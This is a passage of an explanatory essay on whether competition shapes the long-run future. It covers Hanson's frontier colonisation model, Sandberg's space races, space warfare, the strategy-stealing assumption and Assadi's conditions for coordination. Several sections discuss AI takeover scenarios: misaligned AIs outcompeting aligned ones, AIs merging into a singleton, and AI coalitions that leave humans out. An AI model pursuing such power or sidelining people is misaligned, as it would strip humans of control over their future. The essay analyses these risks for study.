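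Even an agent that can wait has to make sure that its successors still want music. Suppose it uses 1% of its resources to check this at each redesign, while a rival skips the check because it doesn't care what its successors want. After 500 redesigns, the careful agent would have less than 1% as much as its rival. The rival's original goals might be gone by then too, so selection would have favoured indifference to successors' values rather than any particular goal. The opposite could happen if unchecked successors often turned on their makers or wasted what they inherited. Settlers spreading through space might face the same choice whenever they sent out new colonies.

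Assadi warns that competition could change what the most powerful agents want before anyone stops it, and they might then make the changed values permanent. A 30-year delay in stopping it would make little difference with family fortunes, since the thriftier family would be only 14% ahead. The same delay could be decisive with digital minds, because a type with an advantage of 0.45% in each weekly round of copying would be 90 times as common as its rival after 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

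## Would competing settlers of space waste what they reach?

Selection would act far more slowly on space settlers than on digital minds, because each round includes a voyage between stars, but settlers would have far more room to spread. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson worked out what selection would do to them given enough time.

### Hanson's model of the frontier

The model treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and builds a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that settlers differ in what they want and that these differences persist from colony to colony. He also assumes that settlement has gone on for many generations and that nobody enforces ownership of an unsettled oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first.

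Ownership would be hard to enforce because nothing travels faster than light. If a seed leaves at 80% of the speed of light and a patrol ship follows ten years later at 90%, the patrol ship needs 80 years to catch up, 72 light-years from home.

Hanson defines growth per generation as

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what a colony has built up by launch time, after paying for the launcher, and C is the cost of one seed. A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to arrive safely. At the frontier, where no other seed competes for the same landing site, G is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds.

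Suppose a colony's resources double every ten years, so that after a century it can launch about 1,000 seeds. The seeds take another century to fly 50 light-years at half the speed of light, and one in 1,000 survives. The colony could launch a little earlier or later.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Average survivors (G) | Average speed, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 500 | 0.5 | 26.3% of light speed |
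| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 25.0% |
| 110 | 2,000 | 2 | 23.8% |

Settlers who launch after 90 years move fastest, but their numbers halve each generation until they die out. Those who wait 110 years multiply, but they fall behind and find the stars ahead of them occupied. The settlers who end up at the frontier are therefore those who move as fast as they can while only just replacing themselves. If they more than replaced themselves, some could launch slightly sooner and pull ahead.

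Hanson speaks of burning the commons because a frontier colony spends everything it has on 1,000 seeds, loses 999 of them, and leaves no more colonies at the frontier than before. The colony would also spend heavily on sturdier seeds. If a better shield halved the danger per light-year, one seed in 32 would survive instead of one in 1,000, so the colony would spend up to 32 times as much on each.

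Settlers who want anything besides speed fall behind gradually. A colony that devotes a tenth of its resources to art must wait about a year and a half longer to launch 1,000 seeds. That lowers its average speed by only 0.75%, but after 40,000 years its descendants are 75 light-years behind the frontier, or one and a half voyages.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a version of his model without equations, Hanson expects life at the frontier to be as tough as it is for most wild animals and was for most people in history. He thinks the settlers could still find happiness in it. He sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, so he offers the model more as a baseline for comparison than as a forecast.

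### What the fire leaves behind

Most of the settled volume would eventually lie far behind the frontier. In the 1998 model, settlers who fall behind through bad luck keep trying to catch up. Each generation stays longer at its oasis and founds more colonies than the last, and it accepts poorer destinations as the good ones fill up. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling, which is whatever supports rapid growth, and leaves the slow-burning trunks. These include most starlight and most of the matter inside stars, which take too long to exploit.

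Much of the galaxy would therefore go unused, and slower groups with other aims might settle it later. A second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover half as much volume. Hanson calls these slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

He also used the model to explain why we see no sign of aliens. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that the material around each one intercepted less than 1% of its light. A wave of hurried settlers could have passed through and left the stars like this, but the stars would look the same if nobody had ever settled the galaxy, so the survey is not evidence for the model.

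By 2008, Hanson pictured the regions behind the frontier as less desolate. A colony might leave behind a few settlers who wanted to stay. If this took a thousandth of its resources, the colony in the earlier example would launch about five days later. After 40,000 years, its descendants would be less than one light-year behind, too little to notice among the random delays of travel.

The settlers who stayed could develop their own oasis and then repopulate the empty ones nearby. Hanson expects at least some to do so. They could live in almost any way, because competition at the frontier has little effect on how colonies use such a small share of their resources. The region behind the frontier could therefore become populous and varied, even if competition at the frontier is ruthless.

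Competition might even make some settlers more cooperative. Hanson describes "threads", long columns of allied colonies that agree not to send their seeds to the same star. Threads that cooperated well would slowly take over more of the frontier, though they would also work together to keep outsiders away.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman asked in 2012 how large an advantage ruthless settlers would have. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

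Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians could put off what they wanted, like the agent that delays its music, and race as hard as the Locusts until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies. Their probes would need extra instructions to stop racing at the right time, but these might add one part in a billion to the enormous store of designs and star maps that each probe would already carry. Since most of a probe's mass would be engines, fuel and shielding, Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be less than four light-days behind.

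Even that difference would eventually decide the race in an endless universe. But the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. Settlers who reach the last of these galaxies have nowhere further to go, so they have no reason to burn what they find there. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact until the race ends, as Assadi suggested for the values of AGI systems.

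Shulman's numbers are only illustrations, but the added instructions would have to be vastly heavier to change the result. But his argument is about who gets the galaxies, and the Eudaimonians would still have to match the Locusts' waste along the way. One reader objected that this plan needed a lot of foresight and self-control. Another worried that the probes might suffer. Shulman replied that the probes would have little room for computing compared with the worlds they were sent to build.

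### How many generations would there be?

Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection can act over many generations. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had earlier described how a civilisation could instead launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy, using a small fraction of one solar system's resources. Each probe's descendants could then spread to the stars around it.

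Crossing the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way in hops of 50 light-years takes 2,000 generations. Suppose one type of settler leaves 1% more successors per generation than another. Over 2,000 generations, the ratio of the first type to the second would grow about 440 million-fold. Over the two generations that Sandberg's method needs, it would grow by only 2%, so the settlers' values would depend mainly on who launched the first probes.

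The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so some long voyages would need stops. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could get 86% farther if it stopped to refuel every billion years. Even so, a journey of several billion years would need only a few stops.

### Why approaching light speed cuts both ways

A small number of generations limits selection, but rivals might still deliberately waste resources to arrive first. Sandberg calculates how fast probes could travel if rivals built them from a share f of their mass and converted the rest, without losses, into energy to launch them. The speed is c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. The table applies this formula to 1,000 units of mass and probes of one unit each, ignoring the expansion of space.

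| Probes launched | Mass burned | Speed, as a share of light speed | Years behind a light beam after 1 billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 86.6% | 155 million |
| 100 | 90% | 99.5% | 5 million |
| 10 | 99% | 99.995% | 50,000 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99995% | 500 |

Going from 99.5% to 99.995% of light speed means sending a tenth as many probes to go half a percent faster. A settler without rivals would be much worse off making that trade. But if the first to arrive keeps the whole galaxy, any lead is enough, so the strategy in each row of the table beats the one in the row above.

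Physical limits would eventually cap how fast competing settlers could send their probes. A probe must carry the fuel it needs to brake on arrival. At 87% of light speed, a perfect rocket that turned matter entirely into light would have to start braking with 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and at 99.5% with about 20 times. A fusion rocket would need about 64,000 times its payload even at 87%. Dust grains also hit harder at higher speeds, and the thin gas between the stars heats the probe. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster.

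Once every competitor has reached the practical speed limit, burning more fuel gains nothing. Sandberg concludes that powering the fastest possible expansion would take very little compared with what settlers would reach. He thinks one solar system could supply the energy the probes need at 87% of light speed. The most extreme speed he considers would take about 100 million times as much energy, which would require less than a thousandth of the Milky Way.

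Rushing could also be bad strategy. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group controls 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light-years away, arriving after 240 years. The weaker group would need about 360 years to fly there directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches a faster probe. The stronger group could have done the same and won, so well-informed rivals might begin a race by gathering resources close to home.

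Sandberg allows for two exceptions. Some routes might be so dangerous that settlers would have to launch vast numbers of probes for one to survive, as in Hanson's model. Or rivals already travelling at top speed might treat each extra probe as another chance to win.

A participant in an online discussion used a small model to show how much such a lottery could waste. Two settlers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which is divided in proportion to what each spends. Each does best by spending a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it owns. They finish with three-quarters of a galaxy each, but would have had a whole one each if they had agreed to split the second galaxy and spend nothing. If ten settlers shared the first galaxy equally, they would together spend 90% of it to win the second.

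This is purely negative-sum competition, but the model assumes that spending more always wins more. Another participant believed that a tiny part of a galaxy is enough to send a probe to every target at top speed. If so, most of the spending in the model would gain the settlers nothing, and they would have no reason to do it.

### Does defence beat attack in space?

Sandberg also assumes that nobody can profitably take what someone else has settled. He argues that a defender who can convert matter into energy could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, so the invader would use up resources on the invasion and gain none. This would not deter an attacker who wanted the defender gone for reasons other than its resources.

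Millidge examined the question in more detail in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one controlling all the energy of the Milky Way and the other all the energy of Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. He concludes that attacking would take far more resources than defending, though he warns that he is not a physicist. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explained the argument in a video recorded in March 2026.

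One possible weapon is a laser powered by stars across the attacker's galaxy. By Wiblin's figures, it could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet-sized target, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. The beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have aimed it using information that was 5 million years out of date by then.

A moving target could therefore be almost impossible to hit. If a space habitat changed its velocity by 100 metres a second just after the attacker's last view of it, it would be about 1.7 light-years from its expected position when the beam arrived, ignoring the galaxy's gravity. A beam wide enough to cover every place the habitat might be would be only about a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth. Planets and structures built around stars lack this protection because their positions are predictable.

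Attackers could instead fire projectiles that steer towards their targets. At 90% of light speed, one launched from Andromeda would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch, giving the defender ample warning if it saw the launch. At 99.9%, the warning would shrink to 2,500 years, but the projectile would need about 16 times as much energy. The defender could deflect the projectile rather than destroy it. A sideways push of one metre a second, a thousand years before impact, would move it by 80 times the distance from the Earth to the Moon, unless its thrusters could correct the error.

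Invasion ships also have to slow down, as Millidge explains in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). A ship that brakes with a rocket points its exhaust at the people it is trying to surprise, and the braking could last thousands of years. Magnetic sails would save fuel but would also give off radiation that defenders could see.

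Carlsmith is not convinced that defence would win. In his talk he said that people often tell him they are confident it would, and that their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, he thinks, peaceful settlers might have to devote much of their resources to weapons to hold off Locusts. A reader of the transcript replied that defence was perhaps 80% likely to dominate in most respects, so letting Locusts compete freely might lose about 20% of the future's value.

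The 80% is one person's judgment, and deriving a 20% loss from it assumes that Locusts take everything if attack has the advantage and nothing if defence does. But if defence has the advantage, Locusts keep whatever they reach first. If they reached a tenth of all galaxies first, the expected loss would rise to 28%. The loss would be smaller than 20% if some good settlers could survive even where attack had the advantage.

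Strong defences also make the initial race to settle galaxies more important. Wiblin argues that if whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, the settlement period will largely determine who owns the universe. He takes this as a reason to expect little waste, since conquest would not be worthwhile. Strong defences would certainly reduce the waste from later wars, but permanent ownership would also give settlers reason to use more resources to arrive first.

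### The physical facts that matter most

The number of generations depends on how far a probe can travel without stopping. Astronomers know the density of fine interstellar dust fairly well, but Sandberg notes that recent results suggest there may be more large grains than they had thought. If long voyages are safe, selection has little time to act on settlers, but Hanson's model becomes much more relevant if probes have to stop to rebuild every few stars.

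How much settlers could burn depends on how quickly they can turn matter into energy. Settlers who had to rely on starlight could not use up a star quickly, because the light the Sun emits in 1,000 years carries away less than a ten-billionth of its mass. Burning whole galaxies in a race would require a much faster method, such as feeding matter into small black holes, and nobody knows whether engineers could make such a method work on that scale.

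A new colony's safety depends partly on how soon it can defend itself. Over a billion light-years, a settler who is 0.1% faster arrives about a million years before its rival, which should be long enough to fortify almost anything. Between stars ten light-years apart, the same speed advantage gives a lead of about four days. So even if mature galaxies are safe from one another, settlers within a galaxy might fight over every newly reached star.

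Staying safe might also waste energy. In Millidge's scenario, defenders scatter into billions of moving habitats, which Wiblin says would use energy somewhat less efficiently than structures built around stars. If the difference is small, everyone can stay safe with little waste, but if it is large, the threat of attack could waste much of a galaxy's potential even if no one attacks.

None of these defences would help against vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. A reader of Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if someone could trigger it deliberately, even a group with very few resources could destroy everyone else's, unless someone could stop such groups everywhere.

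## Can good values hold their own against ruthless ones?

In Hanson's race through space, settlers who burn all the resources they reach get ahead of those who save some. Whether a treaty could help depends on what the settlers in the lead want. Carlsmith therefore separates two problems that are easy to confuse.

Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can prevent many negative-sum races, such as arms races that both sides would like to end, partly because better technology may make agreements easier.

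The other problem is that competition may favour bad values even when nobody wastes anything. Suppose one group wants to fill the world with happy lives and another with paper clips, and they start with equal resources. If scruples limit the first group's growth to 2% a year while the second grows by 3%, the second will be about seven times as rich after 200 years. The second group has no reason to agree to a change, because it is getting what it wants from the competition.

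### Workers, values and what is valued

Carlsmith thinks people will be unable to compete with machines in almost any job in the long run. That would not necessarily make human values uncompetitive. When a parent hires a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. The plan is no worse if the guard is much stronger than the parent. AI systems could do the guard's job for everyone, though Carlsmith finds this a strange picture of the future.

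Good values could still be a competitive disadvantage in two ways. First, it might cost more to build an AI that reliably pursues a good goal than one that pursues a cruder goal, such as getting clicks. Technical work on AI alignment tries to solve this problem. Second, even a perfectly aligned AI might lose business because its owner objects to lying and doesn't let it lie. Carlsmith thinks this second kind of disadvantage best explains why scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* remain worrying even if alignment succeeds.

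### Copying a ruthless rival

The main reason to expect good values to keep up is the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage. Paul Christiano's version, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a comparable strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning money, power and other resources that can later be used for almost anything. If people with good values start with 70% of the world's resources, they should therefore be able to keep about 70%.

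The name comes from mathematics. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could copy it, and having an extra mark never hurts. This can be proved, but Christiano only assumes his version, as a premise for other arguments. Wei Dai, who debated it with him, thought it made more sense as a goal, something people would have to work to make true.

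Dai's main objection is that an AI that defers to its owner will carry out the owner's bad ideas, while a rival AI that pursues its own goals has no such handicap. Christiano answers that the owner could ask for something as general as flexible influence and leave the details to the AI. This helps if the owner can tell whether the AI is still under control. Dai doubts that people could even understand some of the strategies they would need to copy. Christiano himself worries that many people will hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

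### Where copying fails

Carlsmith lists several cases in which good agents might be unable or unwilling to copy their rivals. The most familiar is a moral limit on means: a good agent may refuse to lie, steal or exploit workers. The agent gives up less by refusing when others are likely to detect such behavior. Suppose a lie earns an extra $10, but a liar who gets caught loses $100 of future business. Lying then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

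Other strategies are harmful even if everyone knows about them. If the most productive workforce were a miserable one, an agent that cared about happiness could copy it only by creating the misery it wanted to prevent. Free societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers that far too short a time to rule out a crueller system doing better.

Good agents may also have people to protect. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could use the rest would lose very little by leaving the planet alone. But an enemy could threaten the people living there, and if it had nothing fragile of its own to protect, the good agents could not threaten it in the same way.

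Caution could also be a handicap. Suppose a group puts off a dangerous technology for five years to study it, and its economy stands still while its rivals use the technology to grow. The rivals will gain about 26% on the cautious group if their economies double every 15 years, but they will grow 32-fold if their economies double every year. Reckless agents may therefore win when growth is fast, even if they would regret their choices on reflection. Agents who don't care what their successors value also save the effort of checking, and some values may be easier to spread by persuasion.

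Carlsmith admits that he makes the assumption easier to attack by choosing the rival from all possible sets of values. Real rivals might also have scruples and fragile populations, and competition might never produce the rivals that good agents should fear most. But agents can become more like those rivals over time. A company that at first grows to serve its customers may come to want growth for its own sake. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, observes that such organisations have expanded more easily than those that needed another reason to expand.

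### An opponent that wants the race itself

Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent with locust-like values, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for their own sake. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A rival that wanted to build something could do the same, but it would have nothing left to build with, so even an agent that wanted only paper clips would object to the waste.

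An arms race shows why bargaining fails. Suppose two countries each have an income of 100 units and spend 30 on weapons, which cancel each other out. If both disarmed, each would have 30 more units to spend on other things, so both have a reason to sign a treaty. Now suppose one of them values weapons for their own sake, as much as anything else it could buy, so it gains nothing by disarming. The other country would pay up to 30 units a year to end the race, but its rival would spend the payment on more weapons.

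Setting a good example doesn't work either. Restraint can persuade an ordinary rival to hold back in return, but Carlsmith compares restraint towards locusts to cooperating with a leopard. A partial exception is a locust that cares about how much it consumes in total rather than how fast. It might accept a border if it expected to lose a war, though it would still consume everything on its own side.

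How much locusts would gain by burning resources depends on the physics of space travel and war. Carlsmith also thinks a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds, since its inhabitants would have to be highly intelligent and might be very diverse. He suggests we might feel about it roughly as we do about wild nature. But he still concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least from locusts.

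### Can altruists compete now and spend later?

Shulman's Eudaimonians race as hard as the Locusts and build their happy worlds only after the race is over. Christiano applied similar reasoning to evolution in general and concluded that the future would probably be much more altruistic than the present. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources now, whatever their goals. Over long periods, selection should therefore favour patience, as it does in the models of investors, rather than selfishness as such.

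The argument that patience leads to altruism depends on what people want for the distant future. Most selfish wishes concern a person's own next few decades. If impatient people gradually lose influence, the wishes that still have influence will mostly be about the world's long-run future. Christiano thinks these resemble people's stated moral views. He guesses that, by his own values, a future shaped by everyone's long-term wishes might be ten times worse than one shaped by his alone, but probably not a thousand times worse.

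Christiano argues that evolution has not worked this way so far because animals can't plan centuries ahead, so the ones that directly want food, mates and territory spread. Human parents can plan further, but they can't choose their children's values. Machines that planned well and copied their values exactly would have neither problem. When a reader objected that values might change for the worse before such machines existed, he put the chance of avoiding this at more than 50% but less than 90%.

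Christiano also believes altruists would create most of the future's value even if they held only 1% of its resources. They would then have to do over 99 times as much good with each unit of resources as everyone else. This is plausible if the others fill their share of the universe with machines that feel nothing, but much less so if they want good lives for themselves and their families.

Altruists who spend early lose ground. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* gives the example of people who build a useful bridge even though this reduces their own long-term reproduction. Others benefit, but people like the builders become a smaller part of the future. Waiting to spend solves this only if the competition eventually ends, and it doesn't help anyone who is in need before then.

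In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) accepts that far-sighted altruists might survive but expects them to remain a minority. Companies and governments already plan strategically, and he doubts that thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. If AI becomes the main source of power, rich egoists will invest in it too. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist. The survival index supports his view, since it does not include kindness.

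Fanatics can be patient as well. *Should we expect the future to be good?* models a population in which altruists who care about the long run start at 1% and grow at a rate of 1.5 per period, fanatics start at 0.2% and grow at 1.8, and everyone else cares mostly about the near term and grows at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls back to about 1% after 20 periods because the fanatics grow faster.

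The paper acknowledges that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. But altruists are also unlikely to outgrow every fanatical group. Fanatics recruit well in a crisis because they offer a simple message and a strong sense of belonging. Altruists may be better at weighing evidence and making compromises, but the more they care about the distant future, the more they may hesitate to do anything that could go badly wrong.

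Bostrom adds that people who share a goal may still fail to fund it. A million people might all want good lives to exist in the distant future, but because each can see that their own contribution would hardly matter, they may all spend their money on something else. This is another multipolar trap, and patience alone does not solve it.

### Did competition make people kind?

Millidge questions whether fierce competition favours ruthless values. He points out that the ocean contains a huge variety of plankton, even though they live in fairly uniform water and multiply until they run out of resources. If Malthusian competition made everything the same, a single super-plankton should have replaced the rest long ago.

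Frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common, can stop one type from taking over. Suppose one kind of plankton grows 10% faster than the others while it is rare. Each time its share of the population rises by five percentage points, viruses that attack it spread and cut its lead by one point. It stops gaining when it reaches half of the population. Limited energy also prevents any organism from being the best at everything, since the energy it uses for armour can't be used for speed.

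Plankton are varied, but they presumably don't have any values. Millidge argues that people got their values from the same process. Affection helps animals keep allies who will support them in trouble, curiosity leads them to explore, and anger makes them punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it turns a group against anyone who is becoming too powerful to restrain. Human cultures then developed these drives into ideas such as justice and duty, which let much larger groups cooperate.

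If this is correct, Alexander was wrong to think human values survive only when competition is weak. Millidge thinks weak competition mostly produces random drift. He also expects societies of AIs to rediscover some of our values, because they would face similar problems of cooperation.

One reader replied that evolution could have produced social, tool-using animals whose instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. The need to cooperate rules out some values but leaves many others. Another difficulty, which a reader noted in a comment on *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, is that "values" can mean either the habits by which a creature survives or goals that may have nothing to do with survival. Millidge explains where the habits came from, but a value such as concern for strangers in the distant future may not help anyone who holds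 it.

### Would AIs meet the conditions?

Millidge doesn't think competition produces cooperative values everywhere. He gives six conditions and has doubts about how well AIs would meet several of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What could be different for AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Nobody can ignore a coalition of the others | A few AIs may be far stronger than the rest |
| Gains from trade | Both sides lose something by fighting | AIs that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
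| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to discourage it | AIs that can read one another's minds may not need these values |
| Repeated dealings, memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | AIs may live longer and remember more, which should help |
| Good communication | Allies can make plans and settle disputes | AIs may exchange thoughts directly, which should also help |
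| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | AIs may work out case by case when cheating pays |

Several of these differences would make AIs better at cooperating than people are. The result could be a very peaceful society with little need for honesty or loyalty as people understand them, because its members could see each other's plans.

The most important condition is probably equal power. Millidge points out that an agent stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all its rivals together. An AI with 40% of all military power could defeat any one rival but would still have to fear an alliance of the rest. Bostrom expects that a war over resources would involve shifting alliances rather than good agents on one side and ruthless ones on the other. If members could bind themselves to an alliance permanently, some good agents might end up safe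 inside the winning one.

But AIs could also undo this balance by merging. Human empires stop growing partly because a ruler has to send generals who may seize power for themselves, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. Millidge accepts that such minds might keep growing until only one, a singleton, was left. He hopes it would have fairly good values, since it would have to make joining worthwhile for each new member. However, a member with very little bargaining power could not ask for much.

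### Kindness to the weak

Even a society of AIs that cooperated well might not include people. Suppose three AIs hold 35%, 34% and 30% of military power, and people hold the remaining 1%. Any two of the AIs can defeat the third, whichever side people take, so nobody needs people as allies. A reader of Millidge's talk made the same point from history. Competition has made humans kind to others of similar power but has done little for other animals. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

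Another reader doubted that cooperation of this kind would be worth much in itself. An ally that cooperates only for its own benefit will change sides as easily as someone who has used one appointment calendar for years switches to a better one, and real friendship requires caring about the friend. A third reader compared such AIs to corporations, which keep agreements and protect their reputations, although a world with only corporations would be dead.

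Millidge largely agreed with these criticisms. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always, and that AIs could cooperate with each other without involving humans.

People sometimes help those who have little power over them. In the 1830s, Britain spent about 40% of a year's government budget on ending slavery in most of its empire, although the money went to the slave-owners. Many countries now have laws against cruelty to animals. Tomasik fears that this kind of compassion is a by-product of an unusual period and would fade if Malthusian conditions returned. These examples don't show whether he is right, because they come mostly from societies rich enough to bear the expense.

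Carlsmith's distinction between workers and values suggests how people could stay safe without being powerful themselves. If the AI with 34% of military power faithfully served people, any AI that wanted it as an ally would have to respect their interests. Millidge recommends making as many AIs as possible share human values, even if they don't all share the same ones, so that they could join forces against the few that don't share any. An AI that served people would bring them back into the coalition, but only if it could keep its share of power despite the disadvantages of serving them.

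### How much does past progress prove?

Millidge's case rests on a record of success, since competition among single cells eventually produced creatures who care about one another. Bostrom warns that we would see such a record even if success were extremely rare. Suppose life begins on a million planets and dies out on 99.9% of them before observers evolve. Observers on the remaining 1,000 planets will look back on billions of years of progress. They would see the same thing if life had succeeded on 999,000 planets, so they can't tell from the record alone how rare success is.

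Some philosophers would answer that our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist, which would restore some support for optimism. Bostrom's argument also applies only to steps that observers needed in order to exist, such as the evolution of intelligence. Cooperation in other species is not such a step, since we could have found ourselves on a planet without it.

Cooperation in species outside our line of descent is therefore better evidence for Millidge. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood to feed companions that failed to find a meal. But they do this mostly for relatives and for bats that have fed them before, which fits the view that competition favors kindness to those who can return it.

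## Under what conditions could humanity choose its future?

If competition favours kindness only towards those who can return it, anyone who wants a kinder future has to limit competition or escape it. Assadi examines three conditions that could allow this: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and defences so strong that a group can ignore its rivals. He argues that if none of them exists, competition will determine the future.

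### What would count as a choice?

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushed it somewhere almost no one would have chosen. The test is to compare that future with what the most powerful actors would have done if they could have settled the matter before the competition began. The future counts as evolutionary only if the difference is large and lasting.

Suppose one bloc of countries wants to settle the whole galaxy, another wants to leave it wild, and they agree to settle half. Neither gets the future it wanted, but both accepted the bargain, so Assadi counts the result as chosen. He excludes competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections. He leaves out extinction too, even though a failure to cooperate over nuclear weapons could cause it, because he is asking what happens if civilisation survives and goes on competing.

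The definition doesn't imply that the outcome is bad. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says that competition might, by coincidence, lead to a future people would have chosen anyway. Even then, he is interested in whether anyone had the power to choose.

Choosing a future also takes knowledge. Even a perfectly united humanity could badly misjudge the effects a policy would have a million years later. Assadi leaves this problem open and concentrates on coordination.

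### World government

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. Assadi extends this idea to a government over all of human civilisation, including any settlements in space. Such a government could forbid practices that bring a military or economic advantage. In the interview, he imagines it allotting each settler a share of space and taking it back from anyone who doesn't pay their taxes. Settlers who sacrificed everything for speed would then gain nothing. But the government would have to reach the offenders, which the speed of light makes difficult.

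The long-run trend is ambiguous. Political units have grown from small bands to states of more than a billion people, and international bodies now deal with nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. But no state has ever ruled the whole world.

Governments might merge voluntarily. The American states did something like this in 1789, when a federal government replaced their weak confederation, although it took a civil war to establish that none of them could leave. Most international bodies today can offer or withhold help but can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds them trying to build weapons. A body like this would become a government only if it could coerce countries that defied it.

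The push might also come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of the Byzantine and Persian empires and failed to foresee the rise of Islam.

Hanson expects national elites to merge into a global one that might come to act like a world government. He points out that many countries' regulations are already similar. Assadi has become less convinced that this will happen. In the First World War, Britain and Russia fought Germany even though the British king and the German emperor were both grandchildren of Queen Victoria and the Russian tsar was married to a third.

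Conquest is the other route, and faster growth in one country could make it possible. Assadi says the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates are closer to 3% and 9%. The United States and China would start with a much larger share than Britain did, roughly 15% each by Assadi's figures. If one of them grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce 95% of the world's output after about 20 years. If it grew by only 2% a year while everyone else stagnated, this would take about 236 years.

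The lead would be much smaller if others soon followed. A rival that started at the same size but began growing at 30% two years later would end up with more than 60% of the leader's output. Britain had a head start of decades, yet even at its height it ruled only about a quarter of the world's people.

Being richer doesn't always let a country conquer others, either. Assadi puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, but the North's nuclear weapons and the artillery it has within range of Seoul make attacking it far too dangerous. New weapons could change this quickly. If one country alone learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to dominate the others without being much richer.

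A world government might also break up. Even if it lasted a million years, that would be only about a thousandth of the time the Earth may remain habitable.

### Agreements between rivals

Separate powers could instead agree to forgo practices that none of them wants to see spread, as the fishers of Alanya and the members of the Montreal Protocol did on a smaller scale. To explain why such agreements fail, Assadi relies on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asks why two sides fight instead of finding a settlement that both would prefer. There should always be such a settlement, because war destroys things that both sides want.

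Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100 units, and a war would do 10 units of damage to each. Both know that A would win 60% of the time. By fighting, A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 units and B 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 units is therefore better for both than war.

Now suppose each knows things about its own army that the other doesn't. A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and B thinks it has a 60% chance. A expects 70 units from a war and B expects 50, for a total of 120, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. In general, they can't agree if their combined overconfidence is worth more than the total losses from the war.

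Rival states could resolve uncertainty about each other's strength by showing their forces, but this might weaken them. For example, the United States would like its rivals to know that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack, but revealing the weapons' locations would make them easier to destroy. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors could help leaders prove their resolve. Assadi also suggests inspectors whom everyone trusts as they trust the Red Cross, but he warns that new technology might help deceivers just as much.

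Some leaders also make poor use of the information they have. Assadi thinks governments might not have entered the First World War if they had understood that it would be a total war rather than a limited one. AI advisers could improve such judgments if leaders listened to them.

### Promises that rivals can rely on

Even countries that agree about their chances may not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose A accepts 60 units of the territory, and owning them raises its chance of winning a later war to 75%. B could then expect only 25 − 10 = 15 units from fighting, so A could demand up to 85 units without provoking a war. If B foresees this, it may fight immediately, while it can still expect 30 units.

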